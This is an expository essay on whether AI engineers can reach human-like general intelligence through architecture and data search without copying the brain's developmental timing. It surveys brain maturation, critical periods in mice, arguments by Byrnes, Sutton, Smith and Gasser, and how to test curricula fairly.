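# Can trial and error over architectures and training data produce human-like general intelligence without the brain's developmental timing?

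## Brain development, network training and what timing means

A human brain takes more than twenty years to mature. Its parts mature in a largely fixed order, on a schedule tied partly to the growing body. Could a machine reach human-like general intelligence, the ability to learn and reason across the whole range of things people do, without such a schedule? Engineers would instead try many network designs and many ways of choosing and ordering the training data, and keep whatever worked best.

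The idea of programming a simple mind and then teaching it goes back to the start of AI research. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation, but he wanted a faster method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience, so a programmer could try to simulate a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and would therefore be easy to program.

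Turing expected that nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so he proposed trial and error, in which an experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. He likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He thought this should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change likely to fix it. The machine would not need legs or eyes, he argued, because Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had shown that education requires only some means of two-way communication between teacher and pupil. At an event that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences described in 2025, the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum called a machine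 that starts like a baby and learns like a child "the oldest dream" in AI.

Turing's list of ingredients leaves out the brain's continued development after birth. In his scheme, the design changes between one child machine and the next but stays fixed while each machine is taught, whereas a real child's brain keeps changing its design as the child learns.

### How a brain is built

Neurons are the cells that process information in the brain. Each has one long fibre, the axon, which carries signals to other neurons, and many short branches, the dendrites, which receive them. The point where two neurons connect is a synapse. This section is mostly about the cerebral cortex, the folded sheet of cells a few millimetres thick on the brain's surface.

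Cells around the fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the embryonic brain divide and produce neurons, which migrate outward. The earliest neurons settle in the deepest layers of the cortex and later ones travel past them, so the cortex fills from the inside out. Many of these neurons are excitatory, meaning their signals make other neurons more likely to fire. Silbereis, Pochareddy and colleagues calculate in *The Cellular and Molecular Landscapes of the Developing Human Central Nervous System* (2016) that the fetal cortex gains about 3.9 million excitatory neurons an hour for some twenty weeks.

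Next the neurons grow branches and form synapses. Stiles and Jernigan (2010) report in *The Basics of Brain Development* that connectivity in infancy is well above the adult level, and that competition between connections gradually prunes the surplus. The child's experience influences which connections survive. Meanwhile, a fatty substance called myelin wraps the axons and insulates them, so that signals travel efficiently over long distances. Myelin also inhibits new synapses and reduces plasticity, which is how readily connections change with experience.

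The timing of these changes varies by region. Sensory and motor regions, which handle sight, hearing, touch and movement, mature years before association regions, which combine information from many sources and support planning and the understanding of other people. Sydnor, Larsen and colleagues describe this as a single axis along which the cortex matures through childhood and adolescence. Myelin follows the same order. According to the brain-imaging paper *In vivo whole-cortex marker of excitation-inhibition ratio indexes cortical maturation*, myelin within the cortex grows fastest during childhood in sensorimotor areas and during adolescence in association areas. Outside the cortex, myelin starts to form before birth. *Myelin dysfunction in autism spectrum disorder* recounts that the anatomist Flechsig found it in fetuses of about 28 weeks.

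| Age | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 7 to 27 after conception | Formation of the cortex's excitatory neurons | Silbereis and colleagues |
| About week 18 after conception | First synapses among the neurons of the future cortical layers | Silbereis and colleagues |
| About week 28 of pregnancy | First myelin, in the brainstem and cerebellum | *Myelin dysfunction in autism spectrum disorder* |
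| Birth | Brain at about 26% of its eventual peak weight | Silbereis and colleagues |
| 3 months to the second year | Peak density of synapses, earlier or later by region | Silbereis and colleagues |
| 3 years | Brain at 81% to 88% of peak weight | Silbereis and colleagues |
| 6 years | Brain at about 90% of adult volume | Stiles and Jernigan |
| Childhood | Fastest growth of myelin within sensorimotor cortex | *In vivo whole-cortex marker of excitation-inhibition ratio indexes cortical maturation* |
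| Adolescence | Fastest growth of myelin within association cortex | *In vivo whole-cortex marker of excitation-inhibition ratio indexes cortical maturation* |
| Into the twenties | Last pruning in prefrontal cortex, last myelin in association areas | Silbereis and colleagues |

The dates in the table are less certain than they look. Stiles and Jernigan write that neuron production is largely complete by the middle of pregnancy, several weeks before the table's end date, and *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* reports that some young inhibitory neurons are still migrating into the human frontal cortex three months after birth. In the prefrontal cortex, direct counts of synapses peak some time after 15 months, while counts of dendritic spines, the small knobs on which many synapses sit, peak at around seven years. Researchers also disagree about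 whether synapses form in all areas of the primate cortex at the same time or in sequence. That dispute does not affect the finding that association areas myelinate late.

"Mid-twenties" is only an approximate age for brain maturity, and the age depends on what one measures. *Topological turning points across the human lifespan* (Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues, 2025) used 4,216 brain scans from people aged up to 90 to calculate how a dozen measures of the brain's wiring differ with age. The overall pattern changed direction at around ages 9, 32, 66 and 83, but not in the twenties. The main analysis compared different people at different ages, so it cannot show that any one person's brain changes direction at 32. Gene activity approaches its adult pattern much earlier. In *A consensus atlas of human brain development defines cell type-specific maturation trajectories* (Venkatesan, Nano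 and colleagues, 2026), one type of deep-layer neuron had finished its first rapid approach to that pattern by week 15 of pregnancy, and most of the slower upper-layer types did so three to eight months after birth. A neuron can therefore settle into its adult type decades before the circuit around it stops changing.

### How engineers train a network

An artificial neural network consists of simple calculating units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple formula and passes the answer on. The network learns the weights, which are the strengths of the connections. The designer chooses the architecture, or topology, beforehand, which means deciding which units exist, how they connect and what each computes.

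Training starts from random weights. They have to differ, because units with identical weights and connections would receive identical corrections and never come to do different jobs. At this point the output is nonsense. A formula called the loss turns the size of the error into a single number; for a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight. The computer works out the slope for each one, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

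new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. A learning rate that is too high makes the network overshoot, and one that is too low wastes computing time, so engineers commonly lower the rate as training goes on. The cycle repeats on small batches of data, often millions of times.

A network that learns from scratch starts with connection strengths that do nothing useful. Only its architecture and learning rule are given, and the rest comes from learning. A newborn's cortex, by contrast, already has some structure, because chemical gradients lay out its main areas before birth. Later learning has to work within that layout, as Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) point out in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*.

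Turing's trial and error is now a second loop around training. In an architecture search, people or programs train many architectures, score them, and keep and vary the best. They can do the same with data by trying different selections and orders. Within a single run, though, standard training involves very little timing. The network has its full size from the first step, the data arrive shuffled, and the same learning rule applies in every layer. Large language models do go through a few coarse stages, typically training on a huge mixture of text and then on smaller, more carefully chosen sets, but nothing in the network itself matures between them.

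### Six parts of developmental timing

Developmental timing means when, in what order and how fast parts of the brain and body mature and become open to experience. These aspects of timing occur together in a child, but an experimenter can change one in a machine while holding the others constant, which is why it is useful to distinguish them.

A child hears single words and short phrases for years before reading a newspaper. The machine counterpart of this order of experience is a data curriculum, a chosen order for the training data, such as simple sentences before complex ones. Testing a curriculum properly requires a shuffled-order control, a comparison run that uses exactly the same data in random order. Without this control, a gain might come from including simple sentences at all rather than from presenting them first.

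Experience also affects the brain more at some ages than at others. *Unveiling GABA and Serotonin Interactions During Neurodevelopment to Re-Open Adult Critical Periods* gives the example of a cataract in one eye early in life, which can leave a child with amblyopia, or lazy eye. A critical period is a span in which experience shapes a circuit far more than it does later. If the period closes gradually, researchers call it a sensitive period. Gorzek and Trachtenberg note that language has both. Adults can learn a new language, but people who never heard certain speech sounds early enough permanently lose some ability to tell them apart. Textbooks describe these periods as opening and then closing. Gorzek and Trachtenberg agree that they close but reject the idea that they open, at least for vision, because signals from the eye shape the visual cortex before the eyes open and continue to do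 so afterwards.

Windows of plasticity differ by brain region. According to *The connecting brain in context*, plasticity in sensorimotor areas declines from childhood to adolescence, while in association areas it rises until mid-adolescence. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from fluctuations in brain activity that animal studies have linked to plasticity. In a neural network, the closest match is a separate learning rate for each layer, which the engineer raises or lowers on a schedule; a rate of zero freezes the layer. A single declining rate for the whole network is a looser match, because it reduces plasticity in every layer at once. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence* (2019), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik takes this looser view when she compares childhood to simulated annealing, a search method that begins with large random jumps and gradually makes smaller ones.

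The infant brain adds millions of synapses each minute and later removes a large share of them. Engineers can imitate this by adding units or layers partway through training, or by deleting weak connections. Unlike architecture search, which changes the design between training runs, growing a network changes its design during a run and keeps at least some of what it has already learned.

The developing brain generates some of its own early training material through spontaneous activity, which is firing that the nervous system produces before or without input from the senses. In young mammals whose eyes have not yet opened, waves of firing cross the retina and help set up the map of visual space in the cortex. An engineer can do something similar by training a network on computer-generated patterns before giving it real data. The engineer has to design those patterns, whereas the retinal waves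 come from the same tissue that will later carry visual signals.

The body also changes. An infant who starts to crawl can go after a toy instead of waiting for someone to bring it, and so gets different things to learn from. Engineers can imitate this in a robot or simulated body by unlocking its joints one at a time or sharpening its camera as training proceeds. A model trained only on text has no equivalent. Turing's example of Helen Keller does not quite apply to such a model, because she had a growing body and a working sense of touch.

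The last aspect of timing is the slow overall pace. Silbereis and colleagues report that cortical neurons are produced over 11 days in mice, 67 in macaques and 143 in humans. The gap then widens. Libé-Philippot's *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* (2025) reports that synapses form over weeks in mice, months in macaques and five to ten years in humans. Part of the cause is a maturation clock, a process inside cells or the body that sets the pace of development regardless of experience. Human neurons keep to their own slow pace even when transplanted into a mouse's brain. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broad Collaboration Produces High-Resolution Atlas of Developing Human Brain* (2026) says this slowness lets people keep learning from experience for longer than other species. That may be right, but a difference between species cannot establish it, because humans differ from mice in many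 other ways.

Pace is the hardest of these to carry over to a machine. Clock time makes no difference to a program, because the same training run on faster chips ends with practically the same weights. An engineer can instead vary how much data the network gets before each change in its learning rates, size or body. A slow childhood would then correspond to a lot of experience per stage. Even so, a child's total experience is small by machine standards. The MIT psychologist Laura Schulz, speaking at the same event as Tenenbaum, compared the training data of the language model GPT-4 to the population of Tokyo, and what a child receives to the people in the room. A machine could eventually match a child's abilities and still be far less data-efficient, meaning that it gains far less from the same amount of experience.

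## The two arguments and how to test them

Some people think a machine can skip the brain's developmental schedule because engineers could write down whatever the genome contributes to learning. Others who agree point to the history of AI, in which general methods have repeatedly outperformed designs modelled on human thought. People who think timing matters point either to infants, whose experience comes in an order that depends on their growing senses and limbs, or to the length of human childhood, which seems too burdensome to be an accident.

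### The case for search and data

Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two systems, according to the magazine Asterisk. The learning system is roughly 90% of the brain's volume, mainly the cortex, the striatum (a deep structure involved in choosing actions) and the cerebellum. Byrnes thinks this system learns from scratch, so its signals do nothing useful for the animal at birth. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It runs innate reflexes and rewards things like food, warmth and play, and these rewards determine what the learning system learns.

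Byrnes says the genome gives the learning system a learning rule, an architecture, reward signals and settings such as learning rates, some of which change with age, so the system is not a blank slate. He would still call it learning from scratch if 50,000 areas of the cortex each had a different learning rule. His made-up example is a bird that hatches able to recognise a good song but not to sing one. It practises until its singing meets its own standard. Most people would call that song innate, although the bird had to learn it.

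The argument runs as follows:

1. Most of the brain, including the parts behind language and planning, acquires its useful content by learning.
2. The genome contributes a design for that learning: a learning rule, an architecture, rewards and settings, some of which change with age.
3. Engineers could write such a design as code once someone understood it.
4. Code that performs the same computations on similar data would learn similar things about as efficiently.
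5. A machine could therefore reach human-like intelligence without the biological process that builds a brain.

The second premise already includes some developmental timing, because a learning rate that falls with age is a schedule. If Byrnes is right, a machine may still need such a schedule, but it would be a few lines of code and would not require growing tissue.

Byrnes supports the first premise with evidence that the cortex does not yet control a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs. He also notes that areas of cortex with very different jobs look much alike, which would make sense if they apply similar learning rules to different inputs. Asterisk also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits the idea that the most detailed evolved instructions are in the steering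 system, though a count of cell types is weak evidence of how much knowledge the cortex contains at birth.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador disagrees about how much is innate. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, he thinks animals rely heavily on structure encoded in their DNA, and people learn language easily because they have circuits primed for it. If he is right, that would weaken the first premise, but it would not show that timing matters, because an engineer who knew how a primed circuit was wired could copy the wiring without reproducing how it grew.

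The larger weakness is in the third and fourth premises, because nobody has the design. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from today's deep networks and has yet to be discovered. He says he does not fully believe this. If a machine ran the brain's algorithm, human-like data efficiency would follow almost automatically. He also expects videos, books and virtual reality to replace most bodily experience, with a little real-world practice at the end, because people adapt quickly to virtual reality after a lifetime in the physical world. But a machine would have to move from the virtual world to the physical one, which might be harder.

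Byrnes thinks a machine can do without biological development, provided somebody finds the right algorithm. But according to Asterisk, he doubts that large language models will scale to true general intelligence, so his view only partly supports the hope of succeeding by trial and error over current networks.

The historical argument comes from Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which looks back over 70 years of AI research. In chess, programs that searched through huge numbers of positions beat those built around human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held progress back, while computing power became cheaper and general methods made better use of it. Sutton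 concludes that researchers should build in only methods that let a system make its own discoveries.

Applied to developmental timing, the argument has three premises:

1. Computing power keeps getting cheaper.
2. Search and learning keep improving with more computing power, while built-in human knowledge eventually gets in the way.
3. A schedule copied from the brain is built-in human knowledge.

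If all three are true, search and learning should eventually outdo any such schedule. But Sutton does not supply the third premise, and it is doubtful. His examples concern what a system knows, such as the structure of chess, whereas a schedule concerns when it learns. An automatic search might discover a useful schedule, which Sutton would have no reason to oppose. His "search" in chess also means looking ahead through possible moves, not trying out architectures. The rules of chess determine who has won, but a search for general intelligence needs some other way of scoring candidates, and no single score covers everything people can do.

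### The case for timing

The psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser take infants as their model. Smith and Gasser, in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), draw six lessons for building intelligent machines. Five of them recommend kinds of experience: using several senses together, acting in a physical world, exploring, learning from other people, and learning a language. A machine could in principle have all of these from its first day. The remaining lesson, to develop incrementally, is the one about timing, and the reasoning behind it is this:

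1. Infants' developing senses and movements put their experience in order. They look and listen for three or four months, then begin to reach, and later crawl and walk.
2. Changing this order changes the outcome.
3. Ordering experience in the right way is therefore one of the ingredients of intelligence, and a machine should also start as a baby.

Smith and Gasser think that a baby who could listen, look, reach and walk from the beginning would be less intelligent at two than an ordinary child. When experimenters opened kittens' eyes early, the kittens' sense of smell and its coordination with vision developed abnormally. Disrupting the order in which owls developed hearing and vision made them worse at locating things by either sense. Some neural networks had also failed when given all their data at once but succeeded when given easy examples first. Critics objected that this was cheating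 because the experimenter was doing part of the work. Smith and Gasser reply that a real child needs no experimenter, because the child's own development sets the order.

The animal studies show that kittens and owls depend on their normal order of development. But their brains evolved with that order, and a learner with a different design might not depend on it.

Smith and Gasser's evidence from human infants counts against a fixed timetable. In the A-not-B task, an experimenter repeatedly hides a toy at place A, then hides it at place B in full view. Infants of 8 to 10 months usually still reach for A. They stop making this mistake at about the time they begin to move around by themselves. When researchers put infants who could not yet crawl into wheeled walkers, which let them move around three to four months early, these infants also began searching correctly early. So the experience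 of moving around mattered, and having it early helped. This result supports the claim that order matters, since moving came before better searching, but not the claim that age matters.

Engineers have tried to build machines that develop as children do. In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2023) argue for systems that start with some innate skills and learn the rest by interacting with objects and people, but they acknowledge that no such project had fully reached the level of a two-year-old. So by 2023 nobody had shown that imitating childhood was enough to produce human-like general intelligence, let alone that it was the only way.

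### The argument from long childhood

The blogger bhauth argues from evolution, by elimination, that the human brain needs a long childhood. Humans take far longer to grow up than most animals, which is a large disadvantage, so it must also bring a large benefit. Horses are bigger than people and reach full size sooner, so the time cannot be needed for growing a body.

Children are slow to learn even walking, and bhauth concludes that this is because they use the abilities they already have to build and improve new ones. Bhauth rules out a deeper network because passing signals through many more layers of processing should also slow reactions, yet human reaction times are similar to those of other animals of our size. If intelligence simply required slower learning, one might expect the brightest people to develop more slowly as children, but they don't. Bhauth estimates that a machine could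 go through the same sequence of stages without a long childhood, in between five minutes and a day, if all of its computation ran in parallel.

The danger of birth, the usual explanation for our long childhood, helps explain why newborns are so immature. A baby born with more than half its adult brain size would need about three more months in the womb, and delivering a head that large could easily kill the mother. But this danger does not explain why childhood continues for many years after the brain has nearly reached its adult size.

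A better objection is that bhauth's process of elimination leaves out an obvious explanation for the length of childhood. Children have a great deal to learn about their language, their surroundings and other people, and they can get this experience only in real time. Childhood might therefore take years even if the brain could learn faster. A machine that reads far faster than people do would not be limited in this way.

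In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) finds slow development puzzling for a different reason. Larger neural networks generally learn more from each example than smaller ones, and the human brain has vastly more connections than the networks engineers train, so it ought to learn very quickly. Yet intelligent animals such as primates, whales, elephants and some birds have long childhoods. Many prey animals walk within hours of birth, while a human baby takes about seven months to crawl. A shortage of food doesn't seem to explain the delay, since plentiful food has brought puberty forward without speeding up brain development much.

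Gwern suggests that the brain resembles an extremely large network trained with very high learning rates on a small but varied set of data. Such a network would perform badly for a long time, then settle late in training on a solution that works in new situations. A slow childhood would be a side effect of learning this way. Engineers could test the idea by training models with trillions of weights for relatively few steps while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely", so it is better treated as a suggested experiment than as an explanation. It still shows that a long childhood need not mean that the brain follows a developmental timetable.

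### The Kirchner–Byrnes exchange

In 2021 and 2022, Byrnes debated these questions with Jan Kirchner, then a doctoral student in computational neuroscience studying how spontaneous activity shapes the developing brain. This early firing strengthens or removes connections, and the altered circuit then fires differently. Kirchner suspected that this loop gives the brain some knowledge of the world in advance.

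Kirchner described this as pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model. In his view, evolution supplies the young brain with synthetic (artificially generated) training data, and experience then fine-tunes it. He thought these data might be better than real sights because evolution had millions of years to improve them and because they come in stages, from coarse patterns to detailed ones. This could also help explain why machines need so much more data than people, since a baby starts with a pretrained brain rather than the random weights of a new network.

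Byrnes thought this greatly overstated the role of spontaneous activity. He guessed that retinal waves carry a tiny fraction of one percent as much information as an adult knows, and he suspected that they speed up development by a few days. Newborns have no language and do not understand that hidden objects still exist, so they must learn these things from real experience. Byrnes said that if evolution explains how well people learn, it is mostly because it supplied the learning algorithm, the architecture and the rewards.

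Kirchner replied that spontaneous activity is richer than it seems. A 2011 study found that it statistically resembles the activity that real sights produce, and that the resemblance grows as the animal develops. Computer models, some from his own laboratory, had produced realistic maps and connections from such activity alone. Byrnes countered that if the two kinds of activity are so alike, real sights should be able to do the same job, and the brain gains little by starting before they arrive.

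Kirchner then conceded that he knew of no direct evidence that spontaneous activity achieves anything real input could not. Getting such evidence would mean replacing an animal's retinal waves with real images, which is difficult because a developing retina keeps producing waves. He still argued that timing could give spontaneous activity an advantage. It changes as the circuit changes, so it might provide the most useful patterns at each stage, whereas the outside world doesn't adjust to an animal's maturity. He called this a conjecture and proposed testing it by training a network's first layer on coarse waves and its second layer on finer ones, then comparing it with a network that has seen an equal number of natural images. He also volunteered that his research depended on spontaneous activity being important, which gave him an incentive to believe it.

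Byrnes made concessions too. He agreed that early experience affects the brain more than later experience does. He mentioned a simulation by the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly in which learning failed unless one visual pathway trained before another, and he was open to the idea that staged synthetic data could prevent similar failures. But he did not believe that such tricks explained much of the gap between brains and machines. Researchers had already worked extensively on starting weights and data order, and he expected the big gains to come from different architectures, learning algorithms and training data.

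Byrnes's point about information is weaker than it looks, because a small amount of information can have a large effect if it arrives at the right moment. A learning rate is a single number, but a bad one can ruin a training run. O'Reilly's simulation is another example, since the order of two pathways takes almost no information to specify. So measuring how much information the waves carry would not settle how much they matter.

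The second round, in 2022, was about learning from scratch. Kirchner asked when the brain's starting point is supposed to be, since its construction and learning overlap for years and no single moment separates them. In reply, Byrnes asked instead whether a program that did everything useful the cortex does, and for the same reasons, could learn from scratch.

Kirchner said this was conceivable. Such a program might take a different path and need somewhat longer, but he did not think that what evolution had put into the cortex was strictly necessary. He also withdrew an earlier claim that learning everything from scratch is computationally intractable, saying only that it is impractical for an animal, which has a lot to learn and little time.

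They still disagreed about where the innate information is. Byrnes pointed to convolutional networks, whose architecture makes them detect small local patterns anywhere in an image. Their weights still start out random, so a network can have a strong built-in bias and still learn from scratch. Kirchner, a neuroscientist, agreed that the genome might contribute through architecture and learning rules, but thought some of the information might also be in the initial connections. They also left open how much spontaneous activity contributes. They had ended up close on whether a machine needs the brain's schedule, though, since neither thought it did.

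### Necessary, useful, or one route among several

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. If timing is *necessary*, no machine can reach human-like general intelligence without it, whatever its architecture and training data. If timing is *useful*, a machine with it does better than one without it on the same data and computing power. If timing is *one of several routes*, a machine could also get what it supplies in another way.

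A single system that reached human-like general intelligence without developmental timing would disprove the claim that timing is necessary. Repeated failures would make the claim more plausible, especially if many capable teams had tried hard, but they couldn't prove it, because someone might still find a better architecture. It is much easier to test whether timing is useful, but the answer depends on the budget. A schedule that halves the data a robot needs would be valuable where every hour of practice costs money, but would matter little where data are nearly free.

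Retinal waves are one of several ways to provide a useful assumption about images. Neighbouring cells fire together as a wave passes, which can teach the brain that nearby points in a scene tend to belong together. A convolutional network has the same assumption built into its architecture. The waves can therefore be useful, perhaps even essential, to a kitten, while an engineer gets the same benefit without them. Damage follows when experimenters block retinal waves, but this kind of evidence shows that a brain needs its normal development, not that intelligence does.

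Smith and Gasser come closest to claiming that developmental timing is necessary when they call starting as a baby "crucial" to people's flexible intelligence, but most of their evidence supports the weaker claim that the timing is useful. Kirchner argued that it is useful and gave up the claim that it is necessary. Byrnes accepts that some timing may be useful but regards it as a minor route to an end that engineers can reach in other ways.

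### Four things "human-like" can mean

The answer also depends on which human quality a machine is supposed to match.

The most familiar target is breadth of ability, from holding a conversation to planning a trip or proving a theorem. The amount of training the machine needed does not matter for this target. A system that reached human breadth after reading a trillion words in random order would show that breadth does not require learning in a developmental order.

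That system would still miss the second target, data efficiency. Gwern noted in 2024 that even a mediocre language model had broader knowledge than any individual human, while people seemed to learn from far less data. A developmental schedule could be unnecessary for broad knowledge but necessary for learning as much as a child does from as little data.

The next ability is learning during use. A person can learn a new job without forgetting how to speak. Asterisk describes large language models' knowledge as fixed once training ends, and notes that many AI researchers do not think this prevents the models from becoming generally intelligent. Developmental timing could help or hinder continued learning, because reducing plasticity with age protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn.

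The last target is human-like perception and human-like errors. Engineers can make a network misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly to mislead a person. A very capable machine could still fail in this way. The path of development may matter more for modeling human vision, or for building a machine whose mistakes people can anticipate, than it does for raw ability, because a different path may lead to different ways of seeing.

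Anyone who says timing matters therefore has to specify which claim they are making and for which target. For example, a language model that could learn continuously after training on data in shuffled order would be strong evidence that developmental timing isn't necessary for the third target, but it wouldn't show whether the model sees as people do.

### A fair test of order

The order of experience is the easiest part of timing to test, and even this test can go wrong. Suppose an engineer wants a network to answer questions about long sentences and suspects that it should practise on short ones first. She trains it in three ways, with these invented results:

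| Training data | Order | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short and 1,000 long sentences | Short first | 78% |
| The same 2,000 sentences | Random | 77% on average |
| 2,000 long sentences | Random | 70% |

If she compares only the first and last rows, starting with short sentences seems to add eight percentage points. The middle row is the shuffled-order control, and it shows that seven of those points come from including short sentences at all. Order contributes one point:

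effect of order = score with ordered data − average score with shuffled data

Even that one-point difference may be luck. If five shuffled runs scored between 75% and 79%, the ordered run's score would be within their normal range. She should repeat both versions several times with different starting weights.

A larger gap would not prove her theory either. The ordered network trained on long sentences just before being tested on them, so it may have done better only because that training was recent. She can check this by testing it on short sentences as well, and by training another network on long sentences first. Learning rates also usually fall during training, so early material changes the weights more than late material does. For a fair comparison, she would have to find the best learning rates for each order separately.

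Similar problems affect the other parts of timing. In each test below, the researcher puts equal effort into tuning the versions with and without timing. If the version with timing does better, that shows timing is useful. The result begins to suggest that timing is necessary only if the version without it keeps missing the chosen target after a serious search over architectures, with plenty of extra data and computing power.

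| Part of timing | Test | Commonest way the test misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Order of experience | Train on the same data in developmental order and in many random orders | The comparison run lacks the simple material, so a benefit of content looks like a benefit of order |
| Windows of plasticity | Compare learning rates that rise and fall layer by layer with the best single schedule for the whole network | The researcher tunes the developmental version carefully and gives the other a poor learning rate |
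| Growth and pruning | Compare a network that grows and loses connections with one that has the final architecture from the first step | The process finds a better architecture, which would work just as well without the growth |
| Spontaneous activity | Replace generated patterns with an equal number of real examples, keeping total training the same | The network with generated patterns gets them on top of its normal training, so it simply trains for longer |
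| Growing body | Compare a robot whose body matures with one that has the adult body throughout, for the same hours of practice | The maturing body also changes what the robot sees and does, and a recording might supply the same benefit |
| Slow overall pace | Keep the stages and the total experience the same, and vary how gradually the network passes from one stage to the next | The slower learner also gets more experience, so a benefit of quantity looks like a benefit of pace |

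## What sets the pace of brain development

Brain development could follow a maturation clock that runs at its own rate whatever the animal sees or does, or a stage could begin or end once experience has had enough effect. An engineer copying the clock would fix a timetable before training began, while copying the second process would require a rule, such as lowering the learning rate when the network stops improving. To find out which process the brain uses, biologists have tried to speed up, delay and restart particular stages, mostly in mice.

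### Moving the critical period in mice

Most of these experiments concern the primary visual cortex, where signals from the two eyes first meet. Many neurons there respond to both eyes, but more strongly to one. If an experimenter closes one eye of a young mouse for several days, the neurons come to respond mainly to the eye that stayed open. According to Hensch (2005), in *Critical Period Mechanisms in Developing Visual Cortex*, this sensitivity begins about a week after a mouse's eyes open and peaks about a month after birth. Hensch's laboratory ran many of the main experiments, and they led to the standard account:

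1. Excitatory connections develop first. Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire by releasing a chemical called GABA, mature later.
2. One inhibitory type, the large basket cell, matters most. It forms synapses on the bodies of excitatory neurons and helps control their firing.
3. When inhibition passes a threshold, the critical period opens. If one eye then stays shut, its signals lose influence over the cortex within days, and the axons that carry them shrink later.
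4. Perineuronal nets, which are meshes of proteins and sugars, form around the basket cells and help to close the period.

The evidence for the threshold comes from mice without the gene for GAD65, an enzyme that makes GABA at the ends of axons. These mice release too little GABA. When experimenters closed one eye for four days, starting at 25 to 27 days old, the balance between the eyes did not shift as it does in normal mice. *Local GABA Circuit Control of Experience-Dependent Plasticity in Developing Visual Cortex* found that synapses in isolated tissue could still change in some of the usual ways, so the fault was in the circuit's inhibition. Diazepam (Valium), which strengthens the effect of GABA, restored plasticity at any age. The critical period had therefore never opened in untreated adult mice without GAD65.

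The same family of drugs can open the period early. The mice in the experiment that showed this were 15 to 20 days old (*From Resilience to Vulnerability*). Researchers then altered one type of GABA receptor at a time, in different mice, so that it no longer responded to the drug. The drug failed to open the period early only when they altered the type found at the basket cells' synapses. Those mice still had a critical period at the normal age, because the altered receptors still responded to GABA itself.

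Experience also affects the timing. Raising animals in complete darkness from birth weakens inhibition in the visual cortex and delays the critical period into adulthood. Giving them diazepam for two days in the dark cancels the delay. So vision normally helps raise inhibition to the threshold, but a drug that carries no information about the visual world can raise it instead. The critical period's opening depends on both internal maturation and experience, and experience seems to act here more as a trigger than as a source of information.

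The same process may run more slowly in people. Hensch cites a postmortem study of the human visual cortex in which GAD65 and the basket cells' type of receptor took several years to reach mature levels, roughly matching the period in which a child can develop amblyopia. This is only a correlation, but another receptor often proposed as the timer had finished changing by nine months, which is too early to match that period.

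Adults can regain some of this plasticity. When researchers used an enzyme to break down the perineuronal nets in adult animals, closing one eye shifted the balance between the eyes again. *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation* (Carulli and Verhaagen, 2021) reports that nets also help to close critical periods in the hippocampus and amygdala, which are involved in memory and emotion. The adult brain therefore still has the machinery for this kind of learning, but the nets help to suppress it.

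Inhibition also helps to limit plasticity in adults, which complicates the standard account. Reducing inhibition partly restores plasticity in older rodents. Diazepam, which strengthens inhibition, starts the critical period in young mice but blocks the plasticity that remains in adults. In *The disorganized visual cortex in reelin-deficient mice is functional*, normal adult mice given diazepam while one eye was shut for a week showed no shift in how strongly the cortex responded to each eye.

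Gorzek and Trachtenberg deny that the critical period opens at all. They think instead that inhibition consolidates changes that experience has already made. In their favour, recordings show the same balance of excitation and inhibition when a mouse's eyes open as during the classic critical period. Mice given diazepam early also fail to develop some of the neurons that combine the two eyes' signals, so the drug does more than start a normal process sooner.

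They also think the usual measurement, the balance between the two eyes' responses, misses early learning. When a mouse's eyes open, each side of the visual cortex responds almost entirely to the opposite eye, and those responses continue to mature even in darkness. Responses to the eye on the same side develop later and need normal vision through both eyes. If an experimenter shuts the opposite eye during the first week after the eyes open, responses to the same-side eye fail to develop properly even though it is open. The balance therefore changes little, and a researcher who measures only that concludes that shutting the eye had no effect.

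This is a good reason to doubt that vision has no effect in the first week, but it does not account for the drug experiments, which changed the age at which closing an eye shifts the balance. The dispute affects what an engineer would copy. In the standard account, plasticity starts low, rises and then falls. In Gorzek and Trachtenberg's, it starts high and falls later, which is much closer to the declining learning rate engineers already use.

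One proposed cause of the fall is experience. As an animal uses its eyes, the synapses that bring visual signals into the cortex lose a receptor they need in order to change. Connections within the cortex keep more of their plasticity. The first stage of vision becomes stable, and the animal can keep learning from what that stage detects.

Cell transplants give the clearest sign of a clock in brain development. In *Host interneurons mediate plasticity reactivated by embryonic inhibitory cell transplantation*, Zheng, Salinas and colleagues (2021) put inhibitory cells from mouse embryos into the visual cortex of adult mice. The adult cortex became plastic again about five weeks later, when the transplanted cells were as old as a young mouse's own cells are during its critical period. The adult mice had been using their eyes all along, so the age of the new cells must have set the timing.

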